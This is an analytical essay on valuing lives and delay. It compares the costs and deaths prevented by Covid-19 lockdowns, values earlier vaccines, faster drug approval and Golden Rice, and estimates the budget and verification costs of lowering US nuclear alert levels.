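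These arguments work well against very high values but give weaker support for £30,000, which is only a limit on spending from the health budget. Most of a lockdown's cost is lost private spending, such as on restaurant meals and holidays, that would never have bought healthcare, so it is better to ask how much of that spending people would give up for a lower risk of death. The British government already makes this distinction. The health department appraises its own policies at £70,000 per QALY, more than twice what NICE generally allows, according to *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), a blog post from the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence for new regulations.

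A full VSL has the opposite problem. The British £2 million comes from a 1990s survey about road accidents, whose victims are much younger on average than people who die of Covid-19. Dolan and Jenkins show how much this matters. Using only what the government knew in March 2020, they estimated that switching from mitigation to lockdown would prevent about 177,000 deaths, including 44,000 among patients who would not have had an intensive care bed. They then valued the same deaths in four ways.

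| How to value the 177,000 deaths | Total |
| --- | --- |
| £2m for each death | £355bn |
| A value per death built up from NICE's QALY thresholds | £163bn |
| Years of life lost, at a yearly value derived from the £2m | £100bn |
| Years of life lost, at NICE's QALY thresholds | £51bn |

Dolan and Jenkins did not estimate the costs. The first two totals would justify the lockdown when compared with the £139 billion above, but the last two would not.

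Their third method is probably the fairest of the four, because it keeps the public's willingness to pay while accounting for the fewer years an 80-year-old has to lose. Spreading £2 million over the 40 years an average Briton has left, at their discount rate of 1.5%, gives about £67,000 a year, very close to the Green Book's £70,000. Another compromise is to reduce the VSL with age. *What vaccination rate(s) minimize total societal costs after 'opening up' to COVID-19?*, an Australian modelling study, uses A$5 million for people under 60 and lowers it steadily to A$500,000 at 89, giving about A$1.9 million at 80.

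### How many deaths the orders prevented

The forecasts behind the highest estimates came from epidemic models. In the most favourable scenario of the Imperial College report of March 2020, a full set of restrictions reduced British deaths by 99%, from 410,000 to 5,600. The baseline left out the precautions people would take on their own. Early predictions for Sweden, which had the same fault, put the toll without a lockdown at 80,000, but Sweden had recorded just under 6,000 deaths when Nyman and Ormerod's study appeared.

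Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, excluded forecasts and searched 19,646 studies for those that compared actual death rates in places with different rules, before and after the rules took effect. They found 32, and 22 reported results in a form they could combine. Eight used an index of how strict each government's rules were, and on average these found that the lockdowns of spring 2020 reduced Covid-19 deaths by 3.2% compared with a policy of recommendations alone, or about 6,000 fewer deaths in Europe and 4,000 fewer in the United States.

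Lockdowns prevented 1,700 deaths in England and Wales, according to *Lockdowns were a costly failure, finds new IEA book*, the Institute of Economic Affairs' press release for an earlier book by the same three economists. If that is right, the choice between NICE's threshold and a VSL doesn't affect the conclusion, because even a tenth of Britain's lost output would come to £12 million per death prevented, six times the official value.

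The 3.2% estimate is much less certain than it looks. The eight results range from a 35% reduction in deaths to a 12% increase. The average gives most weight to the studies that report the smallest margins of error, and three studies carry three-quarters of the weight. Leaving out the study that found an increase would raise the average to 4.8%, and a simple average of all eight is 8.9%. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did lockdowns work?* reports 10.7% for studies of particular measures, such as closing bars. The economists' estimate from the strictness index has also changed since the first version, *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns* (2022), which put it at 0.2%. Critics published a comment on that version, and the three economists answered it in *A Reply to "Comment on 'A Literature Meta-Analysis'"* (2023).

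One objection is that governments may have imposed stricter rules where the outbreak was worse, so strict rules would appear next to high death rates even if the rules worked. Herby and his co-authors reply that governments mostly copied their neighbours. When European countries locked down, none of the 37 they examined had more than one recorded death per million people.

A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that before-and-after comparisons assume two places would have followed parallel paths under the same rules, but epidemics don't grow in parallel. If two cities have the same rate of spread and one is a week ahead, the gap between them widens every day. A few deaths per million are also a poor guide to how many people are already infected.

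Herby and his co-authors also acknowledge that some compulsory measures may have been necessary to alarm people into being careful. The studies of strictness would miss this effect, because almost every government imposed some measures. So the 3.2% is better evidence about the effect of making rules stricter than about the effect of having no rules. It is hard to reconcile with the figure of 440,000 British lives, but it doesn't rule out the figure of 20,000.

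### One week earlier

The meta-analysis excludes studies that look only at the timing of lockdowns, on the grounds that they would exaggerate the average lockdown's effect. But timing matters a great deal in an epidemic. If infections double every week, a lockdown that starts a week earlier begins with half as many infected people, and if the epidemic then follows the same course, about half as many die.

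The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 23,000, or 48%, according to the chair's statement on its *Module 2 Report*. This is a rare estimate of the value of a single week, and it is more lives than Nyman and Ormerod credit to the entire lockdown. The two estimates could both be true if Britain locked down after most of the deaths were already unavoidable.

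If two-thirds of the lost output is attributed to the lockdown, it cost £9.7 billion a week. At that rate, starting it a week earlier and ending it on the same day would have cost about £420,000 per death prevented. That is £42,000 per QALY if each victim lost ten QALYs, which is below the Green Book value but above NICE's, and £84,000 if each lost five. At the same weekly cost, a 13-week lockdown that saved 20,000 people would have cost £6.3 million per life. The extra week might have added nothing to the total cost. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks that if the government had introduced its advisory restrictions before 16 March, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

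However, the count stops in July 2020. Some people whom an earlier lockdown would have protected in the spring could still have caught the virus in the autumn, so the number of lives saved in the long run depends on how many would have stayed uninfected until they could get a vaccine.

Lally's own method also favours small, early lockdowns. For mid-2021, when vaccination was under way, Lally calculated that locking down one region to stop an outbreak would be worthwhile if the region produced no more than a tenth of Australia's GDP. A national lockdown at the same date would have cost A$1.9 million per QALY. The regional result assumes that one local lockdown is enough. With a one-in-four chance of having to lock down the whole country later, Lally found that no local lockdown would be worthwhile.

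Costs per life also varied between lockdowns in the same country. According to *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality*, Israel's first lockdown prevented 1,022 deaths at a cost of about $11 billion, while its second prevented 1,970 for $5–6 billion. That is more than $10 million per death prevented for the first and about $3 million for the second. At a VSL of $10 million, the second was clearly worthwhile and the first roughly broke even.

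### Comparing lives with lives

Yakusheva and colleagues tried to avoid putting a price on life by counting deaths on both sides. They estimated how many Americans would have died by the end of August 2020 with no public health measures at all:

**330 million people × 60–70% infected × 0.53–0.82% fatality = 1.05–1.89 million deaths**

Yakusheva and colleagues subtracted the 183,050 deaths that occurred from the number projected without the measures, which left 0.87–1.71 million lives saved. To estimate deaths from the downturn, they used research on how income affects mortality. Poorer people die younger, and economists have used this relationship to estimate how large a loss of national income leads to one additional death. The seven estimates that Yakusheva and colleagues found range from $9.1 million to $38.5 million, with higher figures when the loss falls mainly on the rich. They divided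 an output loss of $2.23 trillion by these figures, which gave 58,000–245,000 deaths.

By this count, the measures prevented at least three times as many deaths as they caused. Whether they saved more years of life than were lost is unclear, because each Covid-19 death meant a loss of 5.6 quality-adjusted years on average, compared with an assumed 36 for each death from the downturn. The measures saved 4.9–9.7 million years, and 2.1–8.9 million were lost to the downturn.

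The figure of 36 years lost per death is probably too high. It is based on the median age of all Americans, about 38, which assumes that poverty kills people of every age equally. Two of the seven income studies followed men who were already between 45 and 62. The estimated output loss, about a fifth of what the United States produces in six months, also looks too large, possibly because American statistics express quarterly changes as yearly rates. Jones's figure of nearly 4% of GDP implies a loss of around $850 billion. With that loss, the same method gives 22,000–93,000 deaths and at most 3.4 million lost years of life, so the measures save more lives and more years of life than they take.

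The estimate of lives saved assumes that nobody would have taken precautions without being told to. It is also uncertain whether recessions increase total deaths. Holden and Preston cite evidence that total mortality falls in economic crises because there are fewer heart attacks and fewer accidents at work and on the roads, even though suicides rise.

The Australian economist Gigi Foster also measured everything in QALYs instead of money, and argued strongly against lockdown. Foster estimated that each month of national lockdown caused a loss of about 110,000 QALYs, while lockdown of any length could save only 50,000 in total. Three-quarters of the monthly loss is an assumed fall in the wellbeing of the whole population, half of which Foster attributed to the lockdowns. The result therefore depends on how many months of reduced wellbeing equal a year of life, which is as much a value judgement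 as choosing a VSL.

In choice experiments, researchers put that judgement to the public. They show people pairs of imaginary policies that differ in the length of restrictions, the number of deaths and the effect on household income, and ask which they would prefer. Statisticians use the answers to estimate how much weight people give to each feature. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which people would trade one feature for the other. Suppose the average household would pay £200 to avoid another month of lockdown, and would accept that month only if it prevented at least 5,000 deaths. Across 28 million households, the month costs £5.6 billion, so people are implicitly valuing each death prevented at about £1.1 million.

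This method can capture losses that GDP omits, such as not being able to visit friends. But respondents don't have to live under the policy or pay for it, and someone who answers during a frightening week may choose differently a year later.

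## What a month is worth when a vaccine, medicine or crop is on the way

Delaying an infection is worth much more if a vaccine is coming, because someone who avoids the virus until they are vaccinated may never be in serious danger from it. Economists have built planning models that use a likely date for the vaccine to calculate how strict a lockdown should be and how long it should last.

### How the planner decides

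Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2021), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing*, model a planner who chooses what share of the population to lock down at each moment. The full calculation is in their working paper, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown* (2020). New infections depend on the number of infected people times the number still susceptible. A lockdown reduces the contacts of both groups, so new infections are multiplied by the square of the share of contacts that remains. If confining a person removes half of their contacts, locking down 60% of people cuts each group's contacts by 30% and new infections by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

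The planner faces two costs:

**daily cost = output lost by the people locked down + deaths that day × value of a life**

Locking down one more person reduces output today but also reduces deaths for weeks afterwards, because that person's infection would have led to others. The planner chooses the lockdown with the smallest total cost over all future days. Later days count for less, partly because of a 5% annual discount rate and partly because a vaccine and a cure may have ended the epidemic by then. Alvarez and his co-authors assume that these could arrive at any time, with an average wait of 1.5 years. The chance that the epidemic is still a problem after one year is then 51%, so after discounting, a cost at that date counts for 49% of the same cost today. With an average wait of three years, it would count for 68%.

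In the main case, 1% of people are infected at the start and a life is worth 20 times annual GDP per person, or $1.3 million. The best lockdown starts after two weeks, covers 60% of the population after a month (almost 50% in the published version) and ends after about four months, when enough people have had the virus for the epidemic to shrink by itself. That is more than a year before the planner expects a vaccine. If a life is valued more highly, the best lockdown lasts longer.

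| Value of a life | Best lockdown | Output lost, share of one year's GDP | Net gain over no lockdown, same unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.65m | About 50 days | 4% | Close to zero |
| $1.3m | About 4 months | 8% | 8% |
| $1.9m | Just over 6 months | 12% | 16% |
| $5.2m | At its strictest for about 8 months, with some people still confined after a year | 32% | 76% |

The gains in the last column are too large, because people in this model never take precautions on their own. Alvarez and his co-authors warn against reading the "no lockdown" case as a forecast. The results also depend on the fatality rate rising as hospitals fill up. In the main case, it rises from 1% to 3% as the infected share of the population approaches 40%. If it stays at 1% and a life is valued at $1.3 million, the best policy is no lockdown.

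### Deaths prevented and deaths postponed

In the model in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics* (Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt, 2020), people shop and work less as a precaution when infections rise. The government can make them cut back further by taxing consumption, which represents lockdown rules. The paper values a life at $9.3 million.

In the simplest version there is no vaccine, so the epidemic ends only when enough people are immune that each case causes less than one other. If each case causes 1.45 others at the start, that point comes when 1 − 1/1.45, or 31%, of the population has been infected. With a fatality rate of 0.5% and 330 million Americans, about 510,000 people die before then. A temporary lockdown would only delay these deaths, and preventing them would require permanent restrictions.

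A lockdown can still prevent the deaths above that minimum. An uncontrolled epidemic has so many active cases when it reaches the 31% threshold that it continues until 54% of people have been infected, and it kills 890,000. The best policy slows the epidemic so that fewer people catch the virus after the threshold. This saves about 200,000 lives but increases the average first-year fall in consumption from 4.7% to about 17%.

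If a vaccine may arrive, with an average wait of a year, the planner imposes severe measures at once instead of tightening them gradually. Consumption again falls by about 17% in the first year. If the vaccine never comes, this policy saves only about 100,000 lives, half as many as the policy designed for no vaccine. In return, it delays the peak from week 33 to week 42, which makes the vaccine more likely to arrive before most people are infected.

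Eichenbaum and colleagues simulate a government that drops the best policy after 12 weeks. Consumption jumps by roughly 17%, but infections then surge and cause a second recession, and more people die than if the government had kept the policy in place.

The paper compares its model with what had happened by February 2021. The model had predicted 500,000 to 1.5 million American deaths without a successful vaccination campaign, and the count had reached 460,000. Without containment, output in the model fell by 5.4% from peak to trough, about half the actual fall of 10.7%. The model also failed to predict the large winter wave, so it is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their timing.

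Iverson, Karp and Peri measured the postponement in *Optimal Social Distancing and the Economics of Uncertain Vaccine Arrival*. They assumed an average wait of three years for a vaccine and made early distancing 10 percentage points stricter than the best policy, leaving later policy unchanged. Deaths fell substantially at first but were then slightly higher than under the best policy for a longer period, because people who had escaped infection could still catch the virus. The UK Inquiry's count stops in July 2020, so it would not include such a later rise.

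Iverson and colleagues solved their model for over a thousand combinations of assumptions and found that whether an earlier vaccine justifies a stricter lockdown depends on how common infections are. An early vaccine makes strictness more worthwhile where the virus is widespread, because the people protected today will soon be safe for good. If a country has kept infections near zero, an early vaccine justifies somewhat looser rules, because the country will benefit from low infections for less time.

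The expected date can also change how a policy compares with the alternatives. In 2020, some scientists proposed shielding only the vulnerable and letting the virus spread among everyone else. Iverson and his co-authors found that a best-case version of this policy did about as well as the best policy that treats everyone alike if the average wait was two years, but led to 900,000 additional deaths if it was six months.

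### Waiting for the vaccine

In the newest planning model, the best policy is to hold out until the vaccine arrives. Brotherhood, Kircher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Age-based Policies for Pandemics*, fitted the model to the American epidemic, with separate behaviour for young and old and a vaccine after 1.5 years. Even without a lockdown, people's own caution and the isolation of those who test positive prevent most of the deaths that would occur if nobody changed their behaviour. The best lockdown prevents about 97% of the remaining deaths, compared with 44% for the actual US lockdown. The best lockdown is very strict for a few weeks, then settles at a moderate level that falls as testing expands.

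Researchers disagree about how much the case for near-total suppression depends on when a vaccine arrives. According to Brotherhood and his co-authors, *Integrated epi-econ assessment* (Boppart, Harmenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that it depends heavily on that date and on the value placed on a life. In Brotherhood and colleagues' own model, the optimal policy prevents nearly all deaths even if the vaccine arrives much later or a life is valued at only $5 million. They attribute part of the difference to testing, which lets a government isolate infected people and relax the rules for everyone else. Their result may therefore not hold for a country that can't test at scale.

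Plank, Sushames and colleagues (2025), in *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies*, use simpler mathematics that makes the price of waiting easy to see. Suppression in their model means holding each case to one further infection until the vaccine arrives:

**cost of suppression = monthly cost of restrictions × months until the vaccine**

Under mitigation, the alternative to suppression, the epidemic ends through immunity from infection, so the cost doesn't depend on the vaccine. Dividing that cost by the monthly cost of suppression gives the longest wait for a vaccine worth accepting. If mitigation would cost $6,000 per person in illness, deaths and lost activity, and suppression costs $400 per person per month, suppression is cheaper for any wait under 15 months.

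The monthly cost depends on how contagious the virus is. If each case would normally cause *R* others, people must reduce their activity to 1/√*R* of its usual level to keep cases from growing. For *R* = 3, that is a cut of 42%. If testing and tracing prevent 40% of transmission, a cut of 25% is enough.

Plank and his co-authors also consider elimination, which relies on strict border controls and occasional local lockdowns. Its cost is also proportional to the wait. They found that Covid-19 in New Zealand in 2020 was close to or above the point where elimination becomes cheaper than mitigation. This finding is much more favourable than Lally's verdict on the country's lockdowns.

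### Getting the vaccine a month sooner

For a country that is suppressing the virus, getting a vaccine a month earlier is worth at least the cost of the month of restrictions it replaces. In Brotherhood and his co-authors' model, first-year GDP is 5.8% below normal without a lockdown, and the best lockdown lowers it by a further 12.4%. Together, these losses leave GDP 17.5% below normal, which is about 1.5% of a year's GDP for each month. With GDP of $65,000 per person and 330 million people, a month is worth roughly $310 billion to the United States.

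*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) put the worldwide toll of each month of the pandemic at hundreds of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars of GDP, besides lasting damage to health and education. The paper argued that governments should have paid for far more vaccine factories, since more capacity means that people get their doses sooner. In a Marginal Revolution post, *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), one of the co-authors valued capacity for 3 billion courses of vaccine at about $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 a course. Expanding capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses was worth $2.4 trillion, or only $2,400 for each added course.

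That step can be turned into a price per month. Suppose the capacity is annual and the world needs to vaccinate 5.5 billion people. This takes 33 months at 2 billion courses a year and 22 months at 3 billion, so the extra capacity ends the campaign 11 months sooner, and each month is worth about $220 billion. The people at the end of the queue are mostly those in least danger, so delaying the whole campaign costs more, because nurses and the elderly wait as well. If a month of the pandemic costs $500 billion of output and 300,000 lives, and each life is valued at $1.3 million, a month's delay for everyone costs about $890 billion.

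The number of lives saved per month is also easy to overstate. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated from official death counts that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, an average of 1.2 million a month. That estimate compares the actual year with one in which no vaccine existed. An earlier vaccine could not have prevented more deaths than actually occurred. By June 2021, after about 17 months, the pandemic had killed 3.8 million people, or about 220,000 a month, according to official figures in Amaku, Covas and colleagues (2021), *Modelling the impact of delaying vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 assuming unlimited vaccine supply*. This monthly figure is closer to what an earlier vaccine could have changed, although official counts miss many deaths.

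The international goal is to have a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first person was vaccinated outside a trial on 8 December, about 330 days later. Meeting the goal would have saved around 7.6 months. At 220,000 recorded deaths a month, that is 1.7 million deaths, and at $890 billion a month, it is nearly $7 trillion. At Watson and his co-authors' average, it would be more than 9 million deaths. All these figures assume that factories would also have been ready 7.6 months earlier. If they had not been, finishing the trials sooner would have saved very little time.

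The value of a month also changes over time. Garriga, Manuelli and Sanghi (2020) show that a vaccine's economic value falls as an epidemic proceeds, if people don't catch the disease twice, because fewer people still need protection. Multiplying one month's value by the length of a long delay therefore tends to overstate the loss.

### Faster approval of medicines

Regulatory review delays new medicines. Patients who could benefit have to wait, but the review may also catch a drug that would harm them. The United States shortened this delay with a 1992 law that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews.

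Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) compared the two effects in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 180,000–310,000 life-years, and that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 life-years. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

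The life-years are "equivalent" because the researchers converted estimated economic gains into years of life and did not count patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun give the same results in dollars. Faster reviews raised social surplus (the benefit to buyers beyond what they paid, plus the benefit to producers) by $18–31 billion, while the cost in safety was at most $5.6–16.6 billion.

Dividing the dollars by the life-years gives $100,000 per life-year for both ends of the gain and for the lower end of the loss, but about $300,000 for the upper end of the loss. The value used affects the comparison because the gain was first estimated in dollars and the loss in life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, the gain is at least three times the loss. At $300,000, the loss rises to $16.6 billion while the gain remains $18–31 billion. The gain from faster review therefore still exceeds the loss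 under the pessimistic assumptions about withdrawals, though only slightly in the worst case.

The upper bound is somewhat less extreme than it sounds, because it leaves out drugs that harmed patients but stayed on the market with a stronger warning, and any that companies withdrew after the study. It's also uncertain whether the FDA would have become faster without the fees. If so, the law caused less of both the gains and the losses.

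The value of each month depends on how much time the law saved. If it brought the average drug to market a year sooner, for example, each month was worth the equivalent of 15,000–26,000 life-years. That gain is spread over all the medicines approved in that period, and it is far less than a month of Covid-19 vaccination was worth.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency causes blindness and death, mainly among poor children. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, studied why India had not approved the rice and what the delay had cost.

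Wesseler and Zilberman treated approval as an option that a government can use now or keep for later. A government that can't easily undo an approval has a reason to wait for more information, even if the expected benefits already exceed the expected costs. The longer it waits while the benefits are large, the higher it must believe the costs of approval to be. They inferred from the delay that these perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year for about a decade. They also estimated that the delay caused the loss of about 1.4 million life-years.

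The abstract quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Cambridge study golden rice opposition has cost almost 2b* (2014) describes $199 million a year for ten years as the perceived cost needed to explain the Indian government's behaviour. The sum therefore measures how strongly the opposition weighed on the decision, though the article treats it as money that India lost. India's loss is the 1.4 million life-years, about 12,000 for each month of a ten-year delay. Dividing the perceived cost by the life-years lost implies that the government behaved as if avoiding the perceived risks was worth about $1,400 per life-year.

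Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* claims that the rice was ready except for regulatory approval, and counts 1,424,000 lost life-years since 2002. The estimate assumes that India would have approved the rice, farmers would have grown it and people who lack vitamin A would have eaten it. The usual objection is that the delay was agricultural, because breeders had to move the new trait into varieties that Indian farmers already grew and show that these yielded as well. Regulators could not have approved the new varieties before they existed.

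The dates give this objection some support. Resource's *Ban on gmos has a high price* (January 2015), a report on Wesseler's work, said Golden Rice had been developed ten years earlier, around 2005. If so, the count starts about three years too early, in 2002. If losses were steady from 2002 to 2013, removing three of the 12 years leaves just under 1.1 million life-years lost. If breeding would have taken until 2010 under any rules, regulation caused the loss of only about 475,000.

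But regulation can also slow breeding, because breeders need permits for field trials and investors avoid a crop that may never be legal. In *Golden rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to their critics that misguided regulations had led to the loss of millions of healthy life-years and billions of dollars. Strict rules probably caused some of the delay, but the 1.4 million figure is calculated as if they caused all of it, so it is best read as the most that faster approval could have achieved if the rice worked as hoped.

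### Benefits that nobody has observed yet

The estimates for vaccines and Golden Rice both rest on a simple product:

**value of one month = monthly harm × share of the harm the technology can remove × share of people it reaches**

For Covid-19 vaccines, death records showed how many people were dying, trials helped researchers estimate how well the vaccines worked, and delivery records showed how many doses went out. For Golden Rice, researchers could measure how many people lacked vitamin A, but they had to assume how many would eat the rice. For a technology that doesn't exist yet, only the size of the problem can be measured. Forecasts of the medical benefits of advanced AI have this limitation.

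An analyst estimating the harm from a delay can include the chance that the technology fails. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a month, and a future treatment would prevent half of the deaths among the 60% of patients it reaches. If the treatment works, a month's delay means 30,000 more deaths. If it has a 10% chance of working, the expected number is 3,000. An analyst can't get this probability from historical cases, because researchers choose to study delays of technologies that seem useful. Hardly anyone calculates the harm from delaying a drug that failed its trials, so an average over famous delays would overstate the expected harm from the next one.

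The past cases are more informative about bottlenecks. A month lost in the laboratory delays the benefits by a month only if trials, factories or farmers wouldn't have held the technology up anyway. An estimate for a future technology should therefore cover every step until it reaches its users, and count only how much later the delay makes it arrive.

Drug withdrawals also show why it matters whether a decision can be reversed. When a drug turned out to be unsafe, its maker could withdraw it, which limited the harm to patients who had already taken it. Philipson and his co-authors could estimate that harm only because it had ended. If nobody can withdraw a technology after its release, the possible loss has no such limit. By the reasoning in Wesseler and Zilberman's model, waiting for more information is then worth more.

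## The money cost of lower nuclear alert

The money cost of lowering nuclear alert levels is mostly what governments pay for staff, storage, equipment and inspections, because the measure doesn't close shops or hold up medicines. Lowering alert levels raises some of these expenses and reduces others. The best-documented cost is only for checking that warheads taken off missiles stay off.

### Which weapons are on alert

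A missile is on alert when its warhead, crew and communications are in place and it needs only the order to launch. The United States has about 400 Minuteman III missiles in underground silos and can launch them within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. Their commander, Davis (2026), reports in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that they are on alert every hour of the year and that 98% of them are fit for use.

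Submarines on alert patrol can also launch within minutes of receiving an order. Those in port, or at sea but not ready to fire, need longer. Bombers are the slowest. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), American bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons, and there are about 300 warheads at bomber bases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days.

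Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide were on high alert in January 2026, all of them on ballistic missiles. Nearly all were Russian or American, and France and Britain had a few. China keeps most of its warheads away from their launchers. Each American silo missile carries one warhead, so taking all 400 missiles off alert would reduce the number of warheads on high alert worldwide by a little under a fifth.

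### How much delay each step adds

The simplest step uses equipment already in every Minuteman silo, a safety switch that maintenance workers turn before they work near the missile. Turning it opens a circuit so that a launch command can't ignite the first-stage motor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* proposes turning this switch in every silo and leaving it that way. Two maintenance workers and two guards would have to visit each silo to reverse the step.

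Estimates of how long that would take for the whole force range from half a day to four days. US Strategic Command said four days in 1994, when there were 580 missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says two, because crews needed no more than two days to switch off 450 older missiles in 1991. Bruce Blair, a former missile control officer, calculated less than 12 hours for 450 missiles. He assumed two teams for every ten silos, an hour to prepare and travel, 1.5 hours at each silo and nine minutes' drive between silos. A team with five silos would then finish in

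**1 + (5 × 1.5) + (4 × 0.15) = 9.1 hours**

With only one team for every ten silos, the same calculation gives about 17 hours. In both cases, the first missiles are ready after 2.5 hours. Estimates of the danger of a launch on a false alarm should use the shorter time, since a president who believed the alarm would not have to wait for the other silos.

| Step | Time to reverse it |
| --- | --- |
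| Remove targeting data from missiles | Minutes, if the data stay nearby |
| Turn the safety switch in each silo | 2.5 hours for the first missiles, half a day to four days for all |
| Block the silo lids | Disputed, possibly very short |
| Unload bombers | Hours to days |
| Store warheads apart from missiles | About 12 hours per missile, and weeks for a large force |

The dispute over silo lids comes from *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish 1998), a critique written at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Advocates of de-alerting have suggested putting heavy objects on the lids or disabling the hydraulics that open them. Bailey and Barish reply that a crew could quickly defeat any of these measures, for example with directed explosives. If they are right, blocking the lids is cheap but adds very little warning.

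### Savings and new expenses

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert and put their bombs and cruise missiles in storage. Bailey and Barish write that the aim was to save money as well as improve safety. Bush also removed short-range nuclear weapons from ships and submarines, which saved significant sums on training and security.

Keeping bombers on alert is expensive because people have to live beside the aircraft. In 1962, about half of a force of more than 1,500 bombers stood ready with crews and weapons, along with tankers to refuel them. Proto Thema's *US preparing to put nuclear bombers back on 24 hour alert* (2017) describes how the US Air Force prepared Barksdale base in Louisiana for a possible return to bomber alert by renovating a building near nine alert pads and adding beds for more than 100 crew members.

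For missiles, lower alert can easily cost more than it saves. If warheads are stored separately, the military needs storage buildings, guards, and crews who practise putting the warheads back. Engineers must certify that a weapon is still safe when its parts are kept apart, and may have to redesign it. Cutting the power to a missile could also make it less reliable when the power returns. According to Bailey and Barish, Russia opposed removing warheads partly because of the extra cost. They call that cost high but give no figure, and they oppose de-alerting on other grounds, so their judgement is weak evidence of how high it is.

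The cost of lowering alert depends largely on whether a government wants to be able to restore it. Bailey and Barish distinguish de-alerting from deactivation, in which a weapon leaves service early because it is due for destruction. The 450 missiles taken off alert in 1991 were deactivated, so the Air Force did not need to keep the trained staff and spare parts. A government that de-alerts a missile has to keep paying for both.

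The cost also depends on how quickly the country wants to be able to return its missiles to alert. If keeping one of Blair's four-person teams on call costs $2 million a year, 90 teams would cost $180 million a year and could restore the force in about 9 hours, while 45 teams would cost $90 million and need about 17 hours. The slower plan adds about eight hours of delay and saves $90 million a year, so the cost per added hour is negative. The real saving would be smaller because the Air Force already employs maintenance crews for other work.

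### Why the budget doesn't show the cost of alert

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year.

| Purpose | Cost, 2025–2034 |
| --- | --- |
| Operating and supporting current and future forces | $357bn |
| New missiles, submarines, bombers and warheads | $309bn |
| Modernising command, communications and early warning | $79bn |
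| Modernising weapons laboratories and factories | $72bn |
| Allowance for cost overruns | $129bn |

Most of the $357 billion would still be needed at a lower alert level, so the full amount is not the price of being ready to launch. A missile with its safety switch turned still sits in a guarded silo, and its launch crew still monitors it. Leaders would have more time to check an alarm, but they would still need satellites and radar to do it.

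The detailed figures don't list the cost of alert separately either, because the Congressional Budget Office sorts costs by weapon. For instance, the $140 billion for silo missiles includes both running the old ones and building their replacements. For years when old and new weapons overlap, the office assumes that half of the operating cost is fixed and half rises with the number of weapons. The formula doesn't include alert level, so de-alerting all 400 missiles wouldn't change the result. The projection also leaves out the cost of verifying arms control treaties, which is one of the main new expenses that de-alerting would bring. To find the cost of alert, an analyst would need two budgets for the same weapons, one at high alert and one at low.

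### A price for watching silo doors

Verification does have a detailed cost estimate. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000), from Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on American nuclear weapons, examines a problem that the START II treaty between the United States and Russia would have created. Both countries had agreed to deactivate certain missiles by the end of 2003, for example by removing their warheads, but had until the end of 2007 to destroy them. During those four years, either side could have secretly put the warheads back. The treaty never took effect, so the estimates were never tested in practice.

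The study focuses on 154 Russian SS-18 missiles, which could carry ten warheads each. It assumes that reloading one takes 12 hours and that Russia could reload eight a day. The existing treaty rules allowed ten warhead inspections a year, which would give less than a 25% chance of catching Russia before it had reloaded all 154. Edenburn and Trost set a much stricter standard, a 90% chance of catching Russia before it had reloaded 30.

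Meeting it takes about 2,000 random inspections a year, or 5.5 a day. Reloading 30 missiles takes almost four days, so inspectors would visit about 20 silos in that time. Few missiles have warheads at the start and about a fifth do by the end, so on average an inspector has roughly a 12% chance of choosing a silo where reloading is finished or under way. The chance that all 20 visits miss is

**0.88^20 ≈ 8%**

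which leaves a little over 90% for discovery. The 2,000 inspections would cost about $20 million a year. A single inspection by a team flown in for the purpose costs $142,000, but a resident team can do 639 a year for $6.1 million, or less than $10,000 each.

Other methods meet the same standard, most of them for less.

| Method | Checks per year | Yearly cost, late-1990s prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
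| Inspectors open silos and count warheads | 2,000 | $20m |
| Inspectors read tamper-resistant sensors on the doors | 2,000 | $4.5m |
| Aircraft photograph the doors | 9,000 | $3m |
| Satellites photograph the doors | 9,000 | $46m |
| Unattended sensors report by satellite link | Continuous | $3.6m |
| Unmanned aircraft patrol all four missile fields | Continuous | $9m |
| Inspectors patrol all four missile fields | Continuous | $45m |

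Photographs require more checks because a closed door hides what is behind it. An aircraft has to pass during the 12 hours of reloading, when about four of the 154 silos would be open at any moment.

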